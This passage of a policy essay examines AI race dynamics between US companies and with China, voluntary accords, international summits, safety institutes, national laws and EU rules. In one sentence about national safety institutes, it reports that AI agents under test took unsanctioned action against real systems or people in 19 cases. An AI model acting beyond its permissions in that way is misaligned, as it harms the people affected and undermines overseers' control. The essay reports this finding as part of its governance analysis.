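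Companies presumably mind losing to each other less than governments do, but they are closer in capability. In Armstrong's model, two companies with an enmity of 0.4 and a capability gap of 0.1 reach a safety level of only 0.25, while two states with an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6 reach 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they show how competition inside the United States could be more dangerous than competition with China.

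Competition among American companies should be easier to control than competition between the two countries. Congress could require every American developer to pass the same tests before releasing a model, so none would fall behind the others by being careful. No authority can impose such a rule on both the United States and China. But American politicians often cite China as a reason to reject rules for American companies. A technology trade group likewise defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as important in the race with China. The rivalry with China may therefore do much of its harm by keeping the United States from controlling competition among its own companies.

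Voluntary agreements avoid this obstacle but are weaker. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that falls behind can break it with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

### What other countries bear and what they have tried

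Countries outside the race are exposed to its dangers but don't share in the gains from winning it. Their governments don't choose how carefully OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model, and the developers have little reason to take harm to Kenya or Peru into account. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choice of training data and safeguards largely determines whether a model can produce them, but people can make the images wherever the model is available.

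Other countries have tried to gain influence through a series of international summits. At the first, held in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. This was an achievement for a host without a frontier developer of its own. The consensus had broken down by the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused.

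The United Nations includes countries that few summit hosts would consult. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can give a small country an assessment of AI's risks that doesn't come from an American company. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a company to change a model.

National safety institutes have had more practical influence because some developers let them test models. In July 2026 Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5, reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten rounds of testing. Britain, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States are among the countries that share methods through an international network of such institutes. China is not a member. Schwab and colleagues find that almost none of the evaluation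 bodies they sampled has the power to act on its results.

National laws have the same weakness. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions cover uses of AI nearly four times as often as they cover a system's abilities, so authorities must usually wait until someone has done harm.

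The European Union's rules could protect people elsewhere if developers find it too expensive to make a separate model for Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that follows them for Europe will probably follow them everywhere. If so, a user in Ghana could benefit from European safety rules that Ghana could not have imposed alone.

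Countries that feel shut out might also try to slow AI down. Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that they could restrict exports of chipmaking machines, pass laws that reduce AI companies' foreign revenue or, if desperate, sabotage data centres. Slower progress might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but sabotage could start a conflict. Leicht therefore thinks the United States has a selfish reason to help other countries prepare for AI and share in its benefits.
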